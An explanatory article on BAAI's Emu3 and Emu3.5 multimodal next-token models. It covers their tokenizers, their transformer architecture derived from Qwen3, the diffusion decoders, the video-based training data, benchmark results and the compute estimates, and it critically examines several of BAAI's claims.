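# Emu3.5 and BAAI's later work on the Emu3 next-token approach

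## Emu3 and the versions that followed it

Emu3 is an artificial intelligence model that reads and produces text, images and video. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) published it in 2024 to test whether the training method behind language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text, also works for images and video without help from other kinds of model. Emu3.5, which followed in October 2025, is about four times larger and learned mostly from long internet videos. In 2026 BAAI announced two more systems, Physis-v0.1 and RoboBrain Orca, designed to predict how the physical world will change.

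BAAI is a non-profit research institute. Founders of several Chinese AI companies, including Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI, did research there, according to 邱 (2026) in *专访智源研究院院长王仲远*. In Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, Huang places the institute between universities, which are too slow to gather the money and people for a large system, and companies, which prefer to wait until someone else has shown that a technique works. By June 2026, BAAI had released more than 200 open models, with over a billion downloads in total, according to 沈 (2026) in *第八届北京智源大会召开*.

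### Tokens and diffusion

A token is one unit from a fixed list, which for text contains words, parts of words and punctuation marks. A language model receives a sentence as a row of tokens and learns by next-token prediction. It gives every entry in the list a probability of coming next, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to make the token that actually came next slightly more likely. The model learns p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the probability of token xₜ given all the tokens before it. To write something new, it picks a token, adds it to the row and predicts again, a process called autoregressive generation. The network is usually a transformer, a design that can relate any token in the row to any other.

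Images are not sequences of discrete tokens, so the method needs a visual tokenizer, a separate network that compresses each small patch of an image into the closest entry in a codebook, which is a fixed list of visual tokens. The tokenizer can also turn the tokens back into an image, but some detail is lost.

Most image and video generators of 2024 instead used diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines the whole image over several steps. Huang compares the process to ink spreading in water, run backwards. Systems that answered questions about pictures usually joined an already trained language model to a vision encoder such as CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. A laboratory that wanted one system to both generate images and answer questions about them had to connect several parts.

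Huang argues for next-token prediction on the grounds that it applies to anything that can be turned into tokens, including robot movements. Huang also argues that diffusion makes realistic pictures but neglects the relations between the things in them. This second claim is largely a belief. The Emu3 experiments cannot settle it because they compare finished models that differ in size and training data as well as in method.

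### How BAAI built Emu3

*Emu3* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model built much like an ordinary language model. It uses the architecture of Llama-2, Meta's open language model, with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, and adds 32,768 visual tokens to the vocabulary. It does not use a diffusion model or CLIP.

Emu3's tokenizer shrinks an image by a factor of eight in each direction, so a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 tokens. For video, it also merges every four frames into one such grid. The model's context length, the most it can take in at once, is 131,072 tokens. This limit probably explains why Emu3's clips last five seconds. At 24 frames a second, five seconds is 120 frames, or 30 grids. At the size the team used in training, that comes to about 123,000 tokens, nearly the full context length.

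Each training example resembles a short document. A caption comes first, then a line of plain text that gives the resolution (and, for video, the frame rate and duration), then the visual tokens. Guessing tokens in that order teaches the model to draw what a caption describes. In part of the data the team moved the caption to the end, and there the same guessing task teaches the model to describe what it has been shown. Since one image contributes thousands of tokens and its caption far fewer, the team gave visual tokens half weight in the loss, the number that training tries to reduce:

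L = −Σ wₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), with wₜ = 1 for text and 0.5 for visual tokens.

Training began with text and images only, in sequences of up to 5,120 tokens. A second stage added video and the long context.

The team trained the transformer "from scratch", meaning that it did not start from an existing language model, though they did use other models elsewhere. OpenAI's GPT-4V wrote about a million image captions, which the team used to train the older Emu2 to caption the rest of the images. The tokenizer started from the published weights of an earlier one, SBER-MoVQGAN. After the shared training, the team prepared one version of Emu3 to generate images and video and another to answer questions. BAAI released them separately as Emu3-Gen and Emu3-Chat, according to the copy of its release notes at Ecosyste.ms. Emu3 therefore showed that one method and one pre-trained network can lead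 to both abilities, but the published scores for the two come from different sets of weights.

### What Emu3 achieved in 2024

Emu3's main rival in image generation was SDXL, a diffusion model from the Stable Diffusion family. On GenEval, an automatic test of whether the objects in a picture match the prompt, Emu3 scored 0.66 and SDXL 0.55. This comparison somewhat favors Emu3, because the team used GPT-4V to expand the test's short prompts to suit a model trained on long, detailed captions, while SDXL was tested without expanded prompts. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 scored 0.67 with expanded prompts, and the newer Stable Diffusion 3 scored 0.74 without them. DPG-Bench is probably the fairer test, because its prompts are already long. On that test, Emu3 scored 80.6, SDXL 74.7 and DALL-E 3 83.5.

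The team also had three voters judge the images for each of 100 prompts on visual quality and on how well they followed the prompt. Emu3 scored higher than SDXL and about the same as DALL-E 3 and Midjourney 5.2. The team gave Emu3 a further round of training on human preferences. It generated eight to ten images per prompt, had three voters score them, and trained the model towards the best and away from the worst. Human judges preferred the resulting images, but the GenEval score fell from 0.66 to 0.64. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the voters cared about overall beauty, which the automatic tests do not measure.

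On vision-language understanding, which is tested with questions about images, Emu3 averaged 62.1 over twelve benchmarks. The comparison model, LLaVA-1.6, which joins a CLIP encoder to a language model of about 7 billion parameters, averaged 61.7 on the same benchmarks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe Emu3 as surpassing LLaVA-1.6, but the individual scores look more like a draw, or slightly worse for Emu3, since LLaVA-1.6 did better on eight of the twelve. Emu3's higher average comes mostly from large leads on OCRBench, which tests reading text in images (68.7 against 53.2), and on ChartQA, which tests reading charts (68.6 against 54.8). Even a draw was notable, because earlier models without a vision encoder had mostly trailed well behind those with one.

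For video, the team used VBench, which combines 16 measures of quality and of fidelity to the prompt. Emu3 scored 81.0, fifth among fourteen models, and the other thirteen all used diffusion. It beat OpenSora 1.2 (79.8), the open model the team had picked out for comparison, and trailed the commercial systems Kling (81.9) and Gen-3 (82.3). All fourteen scores fell within seven points, so the overall score separates the models poorly. The component scores differ more, and Emu3 had the highest score for the amount of movement in its clips and the lowest for showing the human action the prompt asked for.

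Emu3 could also continue a video. Given two seconds of footage, it predicted the next two, and the team repeated this step to extend clips by eight seconds. They showed examples but reported no scores. Video continuation was a small part of the 2024 results, but BAAI's later work built on it.

### The several meanings of "world model"

Wang, Zhang and colleagues introduced Emu3 in September 2024 as a suite of "multimodal models", meaning models that handle more than one kind of data. In their reports on the official launch on 21 October, CGTN (2024) and Xinhua (*Chinese developer launches multimodal model unifying video, image, text*, 2024) described it instead as a "multimodal world model".

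The term "world model" has no settled meaning. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *世界模型到底是什么？* (2026) that there was still no consensus. The article describes a scale from the researcher Zhu Jun's team, which names understanding, imagining and acting as the core abilities of a world model and divides progress into five levels. The team says existing systems have touched the first three levels. *What are AI 'world models'* (Chang, 2026) defines world models more simply as systems that predict how an environment will respond to an action before anyone takes it.

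BAAI's director, Wang Zhongyuan, sorts the candidates by what they predict, as 董 (2026) reports in *对话智源王仲远*:

- Language-centred models predict the next word, and so learn the world as people describe it.
- Pixel-centred models, such as OpenAI's video generator Sora, predict images.
- Models centred on three-dimensional structure, such as Marble from Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, reconstruct spaces.
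- Models centred on visual representation, such as Yann LeCun's JEPA series, predict a compressed summary of what a camera would see.

BAAI places its current work on a fifth route that combines language with visual representation. Wang Zhongyuan argues that generating video does not amount to modelling the world, because a video generator can produce a herd of flying pigs, and a robot controlled by such a model might try to run up walls. In his view, a true world model predicts the next physical state. It has to get the physics right, trace effects back to actions, stay consistent over long periods and work across many settings.

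The 2024 version of Emu3 would have difficulty meeting that standard. Its main results don't test how a scene responds to an action, and eight seconds is a short time. BAAI still counts Emu3 and Emu3.5 as the first native multimodal world models. The label has therefore meant quite different things at different times, and the safest reading is a loose one: a model that predicts how a scene will change, sometimes in response to actions.

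### The line of versions

BAAI's *Emu* introduced a model that learned to predict the next element in a mixed sequence of text tokens and visual embeddings. Each embedding is a list of continuous numbers that represents part of an image. Emu2 kept this scheme. Emu3 replaced the embeddings with tokens from a codebook, which let the team treat images exactly like text.

BAAI released Emu3.5 on 30 October 2025, according to Taibo's *Zhiyuan releases multimodal world model Wujie · Emu3.5* (2025) (Zhiyuan is BAAI's Chinese name). BAAI's researchers explain in *Emu3.5* (2025) that they built it because the earlier models had learned mostly from short or small-scale material, which left open how to train on long videos interleaved with text. The model has 34.1 billion parameters. In its main training, Emu3.5 still predicts the next token, as Emu3 did, although BAAI describes it as predicting "the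 next state". The difference is mostly in the data, where the next tokens often represent a later moment in a video or the words spoken over it.

Wang Zhongyuan presented Physis-v0.1 and RoboBrain Orca at BAAI's annual conference on 12 June 2026, as 沈 reports. BAAI intends Physis-v0.1 as a general base for industry, simulation and robots, and Orca as a brain for robots. 钟 (2026) gave a fuller account of Orca on 8 July in *智源悟界RoboBrain Orca发布*.

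Neither Emu4 nor any other later Emu model had appeared in the news by early December 2026, and BAAI's *Emu3.5* model page named no successor in August. A change of priorities may be the reason. In June, Wang Zhongyuan said in 界面新闻's *专访智源王仲远* (2026) that BAAI no longer did research on pure language models and had focused on multimodal models for the past two years, and that the future lay in foundation models of the world.

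### The *Nature* paper

*Nature* published BAAI's "Multimodal learning with next-token prediction for large multimodal models" in late January 2026, three months after the release of Emu3.5, though Geopolitechs puts it in February. The paper is about Emu3 rather than Emu3.5. Huang told the interviewer that the team had completed the work on the first version of the model in 2024.

Huang says the paper also includes a robotics experiment. The team converted Emu3 into a vision-language-action model, which takes images and an instruction as input and outputs movements, and tested it on CALVIN, a benchmark of long sequences of manipulation tasks. According to Huang, it did as well as models designed for robots.

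Wang Zhongyuan called the publication a sign that the academic world accepts BAAI's technical approach. That seems fair for Emu3, but *Nature*'s reviewers did not assess Emu3.5's long videos, its faster image generation or the claim that it models the world, so these need separate evidence.

Coverage in February 2026 tended to go straight from Emu3 to Emu3.5. In the *Guangming Daily* article *以统一架构让AI学会“接龙” 我科学家为人工智能打造“通用大脑”*, 晋 (2026) explained tokens as digital building blocks and Emu's training as a game of adding the next block. The article presented Emu3.5 as an upgrade on the same path that moves from predicting the next token to predicting the next state, and begins to learn the statistical regularities of how the world changes over time. 晋 wrote of exploring a feasible path towards a more complete world model, which is more cautious than BAAI's own description of Emu3.5 as already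 a world model. The article named planning a robot's movements and interpreting brain signals as future uses.

The interest in robots fits a wider pattern in China. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a nationwide move towards artificial general intelligence through embodied AI, meaning AI built into robots, vehicles and other machines.

Huang went further than the newspaper and claimed that, with more parameters, data and computing power, Emu3.5 had begun to understand and predict physical dynamics, including cause and effect. Asked in the same interview what a true world model still lacked, Huang pointed to the training data. Huang gave the example of a robot about to hit a wall, which needs to know whether the wall is concrete, wood or glass, and said today's models learn very little about such things.

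## How Emu3.5 is built

Emu3.5 has the same overall layout as Emu3, with a tokenizer, a transformer and a decoder that turns visual tokens back into pixels. BAAI replaced nearly everything within that layout, often starting from another group's trained model, which it had mostly avoided doing with Emu3.

### From a request to a picture

Suppose a user uploads a 512-by-512-pixel photograph of vegetables and asks for an illustrated soup recipe. The text tokenizer, which BAAI took from Alibaba's Qwen language models, splits the request into perhaps a dozen tokens. The visual tokenizer assigns one token to each block of 16 by 16 pixels, so the photograph becomes a 32-by-32 grid of 1,024 tokens. BAAI kept Emu3's document format, in which special markers show where an image begins and ends and where each row of the grid ends.

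The transformer reads this sequence and assigns a probability to each of the 282,926 entries in its vocabulary, which consists of 151,854 text tokens and 131,072 visual tokens. Because text and visual tokens share one vocabulary, the network doesn't need separate modes for writing and drawing. It might produce the first instruction as text, then the marker that opens an image, the image's visual tokens row by row, and more text. Each new token depends on everything before it, including earlier pictures, so the same pot can reappear in the fourth step. A decoder converts each finished grid of visual tokens into an image.

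BAAI's code also supports classifier-free guidance, a technique from diffusion models, according to the *Emu3.5* model page. The transformer scores each possible token twice, once with the prompt (c) and once without it (u), and the software exaggerates the difference by using u + s(c − u) as the token's score. A larger s makes the picture match the prompt more closely.

### The transformer

The transformer is decoder-only, meaning that a single stack of layers reads and extends one sequence, and each position can use information only from the positions before it. The term is unrelated to the image decoders described below. BAAI configured the two models as follows.

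| | Emu3 | Emu3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 billion | 34.1 billion |
| Layers | 32 | 64 |
| Hidden size | 4,096 | 5,120 |
| Intermediate size | 14,336 | 25,600 |
| Query heads / key-value heads | 32 / 8 | 64 / 8 |
| Text tokens | 151,854 | 151,854 |
| Visual tokens | 32,768 | 131,072 |
| Context length in tokens | 131,072 | 32,768 |
| Pixels per visual token | 8 × 8 | 16 × 16 |

The hidden size, 5,120, is how many numbers represent each token as it passes through the layers. Each layer first uses attention to bring in information from earlier tokens. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately, expanding its 5,120 numbers to 25,600 (the intermediate size) and shrinking them back.

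In attention, each token has a query, which the layer compares with the keys of all earlier tokens. Where a query and a key match well, the layer mixes in that earlier token's values. Emu3.5 does this 64 times in parallel per layer, in units called heads. During generation, the keys and values of every earlier token must stay in memory, which takes a lot of space for long sequences. Grouped-query attention reduces memory use by having eight query heads share one set of keys and values, so each layer stores eight sets instead of 64. If each head uses 128 numbers and each number takes two bytes, a full context of 32,768 tokens needs about 8.6 gigabytes, compared with about 69 gigabytes without sharing.

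Judging from these numbers, Emu3.5 almost certainly began as Qwen3-32B. *Emu3.5* states that BAAI initialized the transformer from Qwen3, Alibaba's 2025 family of language models, but does not name a size there. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists six dense models (models that use all their parameters for every token), and only the largest, Qwen3-32B, has 64 layers with 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads. Its heads use 128 numbers each, according to *CompKV* (2026). With that value, one layer of Emu3.5 should contain about 94 million parameters for attention and 393 million for the feed-forward network. Sixty-four such layers come to 31.2 billion parameters, the same figure BAAI gives for the transformer layers.

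The remaining 2.9 billion parameters form two tables with 5,120 numbers for every vocabulary entry, one for reading tokens and one for predicting them. Qwen3 has no entries for Emu3.5's visual tokens, so BAAI had to train about 1.3 billion of these parameters, or 4% of the model, from scratch. BAAI also mentions adding QK-Norm, which rescales queries and keys to keep training stable. Emu3 lacked it, but *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) shows that Qwen3 already had it. The larger vocabulary is the main visible change to the Qwen3 design.

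Emu3.5 has a context of 32,768 tokens, a quarter of Emu3's, but each image also takes a quarter as many tokens, so both models can fit 32 images at 512 by 512 pixels. Emu3 filled its context with about five seconds of consecutive video frames. To learn from longer videos, Emu3.5 uses keyframes, single frames that each stand for a scene or a step. BAAI's training videos yielded 0.27 keyframes per second on average, so 32 keyframes cover almost two minutes, or somewhat less once the accompanying text takes up part of the context. The transformer no longer models the motion between them. At 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, eight images would fill the context completely, so only seven fit alongside some text.

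### How the visual tokenizer works

The visual tokenizer has 455 million parameters. Its encoder shrinks an image 16-fold in each direction and produces a list of 256 numbers, called a feature, for each position in the resulting grid. The tokenizer then replaces each feature with the best match from a codebook of 131,072 codes, each also a list of 256 numbers. The token is that code's position in the codebook.

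A larger codebook should preserve more detail, but only if the tokenizer uses it. The usual training method updates only the codes the encoder selects at each step. As the encoder changes, the unselected codes stay fixed and become less likely to match its output. *Scalable Image Tokenization with Index Backpropagation Quantization* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this collapse in code use with VQGAN, an influential earlier tokenizer. When VQGAN had 16,384 codes of 256 numbers each, the share in use fell from 68% to 0.002% after one pass through the training data.

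Their remedy, index backpropagation quantization (IBQ), adjusts every code at every step, and BAAI adopted it for Emu3.5. Zhuoyan Luo, one of the two lead authors of the IBQ paper, is also among the core contributors to Emu3.5's tokenizer. The method first converts the similarity between a feature z and each code Cₖ into a probability:

pₖ = exp(z · Cₖ) / Σⱼ exp(z · Cⱼ)

It selects the code with the highest probability and writes the choice as a vector h, which has a 1 for that code and a 0 for all the others. It then replaces h with

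h − stop(p) + p

where "stop" marks a quantity that the training software must treat as a constant. When the tokenizer processes an image, the last two terms cancel out and only the selected code remains. When training works backwards to find out how each parameter affected the error, the constant drops out and p does not. Since p depends on every code, every code receives an adjustment, and the ones most similar to the feature receive the largest.

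In Shi and colleagues' experiments, switching VQGAN to IBQ lowered reconstruction FID from 3.98 to 1.67 and raised codebook use from 5% to 98%. Reconstruction FID measures quality by comparing the overall statistics of a set of original images with those of their reconstructions (lower is better). With further refinements and 262,144 codes, twice as many as in Emu3.5, the score reached 1.00 with 84% of the codes in use.

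BAAI also used an outside network, SigLIP, to train the tokenizer. Like CLIP, SigLIP learned to match images with their captions, so its internal features reflect what an image shows as well as its colors and edges. During training, BAAI pushed the intermediate outputs of the tokenizer's decoder towards SigLIP's features for the same image, which requires the tokens to carry some information about content. This is a mild form of semantic training. *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) describes a more direct form in a tokenizer called UniTok, whose training compares images with text through CLIP's text encoder.

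*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Swiss language model that uses Emu3.5's tokenizer, states that the tokenizer learned only from reconstructing pixels. But BAAI's list of training objectives includes the SigLIP term and names the exact SigLIP model, so BAAI's account is more likely to be right. The Swiss team may have meant only that the tokenizer's training did not use captions directly, which is true.

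### What the tokens preserve

An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes a 64-by-64 grid of 4,096 tokens. Each token is one of 131,072 codes and takes 17 bits to store (2¹⁷ = 131,072), so the whole image takes up at most 69,632 bits, or about 8.7 kilobytes. The uncompressed image, with three bytes per pixel, takes up 3.1 megabytes, about 360 times as much.

Emu3 needed 8,100 tokens for an image of 720 by 720 pixels, which has only half as many pixels as the Emu3.5 image. Its codebook has 32,768 entries, but its tokenizer uses only the first half of them for still images, as *Spatial Token Interleaving and Two-Pass BP Decoding for Semantic Image Transmission* (2026) notes. Each token can therefore hold 14 bits, rather than the 15 that the full codebook would allow, and the 8,100 tokens can hold 14.2 kilobytes. Per pixel, Emu3.5's tokens can hold less than a third as much information as Emu3's.

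BAAI tested the tokenizer by encoding images of 512 by 512 pixels, decoding them and checking what was preserved. For text, it used TokBench, which measures how much of the writing in an image remains readable. Emu3.5's plain decoder, the one trained as part of the tokenizer, scored 41.5% for text accuracy. The best competitor in the comparison, the tokenizer of an image generator called VAR, scored 29.3%. Emu3.5's score is an average over three sizes of text, with 72% for large text, 40% for medium and 13% for small. The tokenizer therefore makes most small print illegible before the transformer processes it.

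Emu3.5 had less of an advantage on other kinds of content. It scored 0.22 for similarity to the original when reconstructing faces, slightly below VAR's 0.24. On a set of 60,000 varied images assembled by BAAI, its reconstruction FID was 0.42, against 0.45 for the next best, a version of Open-MAGVIT2. BAAI had deliberately included text-rich and face-rich images in the tokenizer's training data, which appears to have helped with text far more than with faces.

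That comparison covered only tokenizers that shrink images by a factor of 16, so it left out Emu3's. BAAI nevertheless writes that the new tokenizer achieves "superior reconstruction quality" with a quarter of Emu3's tokens. Xu and colleagues compared the two directly on 350 images, including photographs, charts, documents and medical scans, and Emu3's tokenizer did better on nearly every measure. On peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures pixel-by-pixel accuracy, Emu3.5's tokenizer was 2.7 decibels worse on average, which corresponds to nearly twice the squared error. The gap was largest, at 3 decibels or more, on charts and diagrams, medical images and documents. The two were almost level only on aerial and satellite images.

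The sample is small, but the result is expected given the difference in bits per pixel. BAAI's claim is true relative to other tokenizers with the same compression, but probably not relative to Emu3's. The tradeoff may still have been a good one for a model that has to handle dozens of images in one sequence. The Apertus team chose the Emu3.5 tokenizer despite its own test results because it wanted the shorter sequences.

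Some of these losses can be avoided even with a single token for each 16 by 16 block. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) introduces a tokenizer that also uses one token per block, with a somewhat larger codebook of 196,560 entries. On about 178,000 images, NVIDIA measured a PSNR of 29.57 decibels for its own tokenizer and 26.08 for Emu3.5's. NVIDIA's tokenizer was also seven times faster at encoding and eleven times faster at decoding when processing one image at a time. NVIDIA was testing its own product and may have chosen favorable conditions, but a gap of 3.5 decibels is large and suggests that Emu3.5's tokenizer was no longer the best of its kind by November 2026, a year after its release. BAAI's team had already said in 2025 that it wanted to improve the tokenizer, with stronger compression and more faithful reconstruction.

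### Decoders built from diffusion models

Emu3.5 can use a second image decoder in place of the plain one. BAAI built it by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium, an open diffusion model, to generate images guided by visual tokens. Its images have twice the width and height of the plain decoder's. It originally needed 50 refinement steps per image, but BAAI trained a small set of additional weights that reduced this to four and made decoding about ten times faster.

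With this decoder, text accuracy rose from 41.5% to 51.1% using the same tokens. A second text measure, which gives partial credit for nearly correct words, rose from 65.4% to 70.5%. The similarity of faces to the originals did not change. The two measures of general image quality, for which lower is better, got slightly worse. Reconstruction FID went from 0.42 to 0.49, and LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look to a person, went from 0.08 to 0.10. A likely explanation is that the diffusion decoder fills in details that the tokens do not specify, based on what images usually look like. That works well for letters, which have a limited number of shapes, but elsewhere it can produce sharp, realistic details that were not in the original.

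BAAI states that Emu3.5 generates images at up to 2K resolution. In pre-training, the transformer worked with at most 4,096 visual tokens per image, enough for 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Presumably, a 2,048 by 2,048 image is made from the same 8.7 kilobytes of token information, and the diffusion decoder adds the remaining detail. But BAAI's main image benchmarks used outputs of about 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The plain decoder produces that resolution from a full grid of 4,096 tokens, so Stable Diffusion probably didn't contribute to those scores.

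Video depends on diffusion much more heavily. Emu3 predicted every token of every group of frames, and its tokenizer decoded them directly into video. Emu3.5's transformer produces only keyframes, and a separate diffusion-based decoder creates the frames between them. BAAI started this decoder from the 5-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2, an open video generator. The decoder takes the keyframes' codes, a mask that marks which frames are given, and optionally text describing what happens from one keyframe to the next. The mask allows the number of keyframes to vary.

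BAAI trained this decoder first on one-second clips, with four images for every video, then on clips of two to five seconds, and finally at higher resolution. Splitting the work between two models is reasonable because a transformer that had to predict every frame would exhaust its context within seconds. But when a ball rolls across a table in an Emu3.5 video, the transformer predicts only where the ball is at a few moments, and a diffusion model generates the motion in between. *Emu3.5* does not include a test of video quality like the VBench comparison for Emu3, so there is no measurement of how well the two parts work together.

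### Is next-token prediction still all you need?

BAAI's 2024 paper "Emu3: Next-Token Prediction is All You Need" presented its method as "eliminating the need for diffusion or compositional approaches entirely", where "compositional" means assembled from separately trained parts. It also presented the model's lack of a pre-trained language model as an advantage. Emu3.5, by contrast, has a pre-trained language model at its core, and two diffusion models are available to finish its output. A model related to CLIP helped to train its tokenizer.

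There is still a good case that the core of the system has not changed. One transformer handles text and images with one vocabulary, and its only pre-training objective was again to predict the next token, with visual tokens at half weight as before. It has no adapters for particular kinds of input and no separate output stages for particular tasks. Starting from Qwen3 changes the initial weights but not how the finished model runs. Starting from a language model is also common practice, and NVIDIA's image generator in *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* likewise began as one and predicts visual tokens one at a time. Any model that works with visual tokens needs a network to decode them into pixels, and Emu3 had one too. For still images, the diffusion decoder is optional and runs only after the transformer has determined the content.

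BAAI's published weights support this view. The model page offers a general model, a version specialized for single images, and the tokenizer, and BAAI describes the first two as "pure next-token predictors". Emu3 came as two separate models, while the general Emu3.5 model mixes text and images in a single answer and in this respect is closer to the original idea. BAAI still recommends the specialized version for the best single images.

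Emu3.5 is arguably a hybrid. In "Next-Token Prediction is All You Need", BAAI tested whether that method alone was enough to train Emu3 from scratch. Emu3.5 can't repeat that test at a larger scale because it starts from Alibaba's Qwen3. If it writes better instructions or follows prompts more closely than Emu3, part of the credit may belong to Qwen3's training, and BAAI has not published a version trained from scratch that would show how much. The description of Emu3.5 as trained "end-to-end" applies only to the transformer, since BAAI trained the tokenizer and the two diffusion decoders separately. The fast mode that BAAI advertises, Discrete Diffusion Adaptation (DiDA), also replaces next-token prediction with a form of diffusion inside the transformer whenever it generates an image.

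Whether Emu3.5 is a "hybrid" depends on what a user asks it to generate. In the published version, it produces text and still images by next-token prediction, as Emu3 does, except that it was built from the pre-trained Qwen3. Its videos clearly come from both the transformer and a diffusion model. Only Emu3 therefore supports the broad 2024 claim that diffusion and pre-trained components are unnecessary. Emu3.5 is evidence for the narrower claim that a single next-token predictor can determine the content of long sequences of text and images, with other models used to prepare it and finish its output.

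## The training record: data, loss curves and rewards

More than half of Emu3.5's training data came from internet videos. BAAI collected about 63 million of them from open datasets, public websites and partner organizations. They average 6.5 minutes and total about 790 years of footage. Their subjects include education, how-to guides, sports, gaming, travel and animation. A next-token predictor can't train on a video file directly, so BAAI first turned each video into a sequence of pictures and words.

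### From videos to training sequences

According to *Emu3.5*, BAAI split each video into scenes with the program PySceneDetect, then took the middle frame of each short scene and frames at regular intervals from longer ones. BAAI reports that this kept more of the important content than sampling at a constant rate, with fewer redundant frames. The average was 0.27 keyframes per second, or about 105 for a video of average length.

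Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, transcribes the soundtrack and records the time of each word. Another program uses pauses and grammar to split the transcript into phrases and sentences. BAAI then arranges the frames and text by time. A cooking video might become a picture of whole onions, the words "slice these thinly", a picture of sliced onions, the words "now heat the oil", and so on. To predict the second picture well, the model has to learn what slicing does to an onion. Nobody has to label the data, because the people who made the videos have already put words and pictures together.

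Whisper transcribes only speech, so the process also discards music and other sounds, and it loses most movement. A glass takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table to the floor, so the training sequence would probably show an intact glass and then a broken one, with nothing in between. The "next state" in the training data is therefore usually the scene a few seconds later.

BAAI filtered the videos in two rounds. Before the first stage of training, it removed very short or low-resolution videos, reduced the share of silent ones and balanced the languages. It also used a face detector and one of Alibaba's Qwen vision models to remove "talking-head" videos, which contain plenty of speech but hardly any visual change. For the second stage, BAAI added stricter tests. One model scored the clarity of each frame, two others compared keyframes to find near-duplicates to drop, and a language model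 scored the transcripts.

The second stage also had more text. In the first, the only text was the speech in the videos, which often doesn't describe what is on the screen. For the second, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an Alibaba model that reads images, wrote a detailed caption for every scene. A language model divided each transcript into sections, summarized them, and then combined the transcript, sections and captions into one summary of the whole sample. These additions probably made the text match the pictures much more closely. Emu3.5 therefore learned partly from Qwen's descriptions of the videos.

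### What "long-horizon" means

At 1,024 tokens per image, the maximum in the first stage, the context holds only about two minutes of video, though BAAI describes these sequences as "long-horizon". A whole video of average length would need about 108,000 tokens, more than three times what fits. Emu3.5 could therefore learn how events a minute apart are related, such as slicing onions and putting them in a pan, but had no direct way to learn how the first minute of a video relates to the sixth.

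Higher resolution shortens the span further. In the second stage, each image took up to 4,096 tokens. Seven images of that size fit, covering about 26 seconds at the average rate. The true span may have been longer, because removing near-duplicates leaves larger gaps between the remaining frames.

Two minutes is still much longer than Emu3's five-second clips. The term seems fair when compared with the short clips that most video generators train on, as long as it's clear that the model receives the two minutes as about thirty still images.

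### The rest of the data

BAAI mixed the videos with four other kinds of data. The last column below is an estimate, calculated by multiplying BAAI's sampling shares by the length of each stage, assuming the shares refer to tokens.

| Data | Amount collected | Share of stage 1 | Share of stage 2 | Tokens used (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interleaved video | 63 million videos | 55% | 55% | 7.6 |
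| Text only | 3 trillion tokens | 20% | 18% | 2.7 |
| Image-text pairs | 500 million | 20% | 16% | 2.6 |
| Video-text pairs | 30 million | 5% | 8% | 0.8 |
| Any-to-image (X2I) | 27 million | 0% | 3% | 0.1 |

BAAI took most of the paired images from Emu3's training data and gave them new captions using Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It added images from open image generators and public collections of questions and answers about images. For the video-text pairs, it selected clips with enough movement, took one frame per second, and placed clips from the same video one after another. It also included English and Chinese text, partly to preserve the model's initial language skills.

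Each X2I sample consists of an instruction, usually with one or more input images, and a single image as the answer. BAAI combined about ten public datasets with a large private collection it built from videos and web images. Some of the public data came from other companies' models. ShareGPT-4o-Image, for example, contains pictures made by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The *Emu3.5* model page advertises "over 10 trillion interleaved tokens from video frames and transcripts", which appears to be an overstatement. The first stage used just over 10 trillion tokens of all kinds, of which about 5.7 trillion were interleaved video. Interleaved video totaled about 7.6 trillion tokens across both stages.

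The same figures give a rough estimate of how often each example appeared in training. Before filtering, 63 million videos with 105 keyframes each would yield about 6.8 trillion visual tokens at first-stage resolution, more than the 5.7 trillion that the stage used. Most videos therefore probably appeared about once, unless the first filter removed a large share of them. The model also made about one pass through the text corpus. But 500 million image-text pairs contain a little over half a trillion tokens at that resolution, and the stage used 2.1 trillion, so each pair may have appeared around four times. That number could be lower if BAAI did not count the artificial images among the 500 million.

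### The objective and the two stages

BAAI trained on all of this data with the same weighted next-token cross-entropy loss it had used for Emu3. The loss has no separate term for correct physics or for keeping a character's face the same from one picture to the next. If the model learns these things, it is because they help it predict tokens.

Images carry most of the weight in the training objective, even though each visual token counts half as much as a text token. A keyframe of 1,024 tokens counts as much as 512 text tokens. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, about nine words, or perhaps twelve tokens, accompany each keyframe. The images in the first-stage videos therefore had roughly 40 times the weight of the words.

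The two stages differed mainly in image resolution, data quality and learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model's parameters.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 700,000 | 240,000 |
| Tokens | 10.3 trillion | 3.5 trillion |
| Peak learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Visual tokens per image | up to 1,024 | 1,024 to 4,096 |

BAAI's token counts agree with its other settings. Each step used 448 sequences of 32,768 tokens, which comes to 10.3 trillion tokens over the 700,000 steps of stage 1. The same calculation for stage 2 gives 3.5 trillion. Elsewhere in *Emu3.5*, BAAI rounds the second stage to 3 trillion and the total to 13 trillion, although the two stages add up to 13.8 trillion. Padding may account for part of the difference, because in stage 2 BAAI filled incomplete sequences with empty positions, which the larger count would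 include even though the model learned nothing from them.

### How much computation this took

BAAI does not give a figure for computation, but there is a standard way to estimate it. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, use the approximation C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For Emu3.5 this gives

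C ≈ 6 × (34.1 × 10⁹) × (13.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

A thousand chips that each sustained 400 trillion operations a second would need about 80 days for this.

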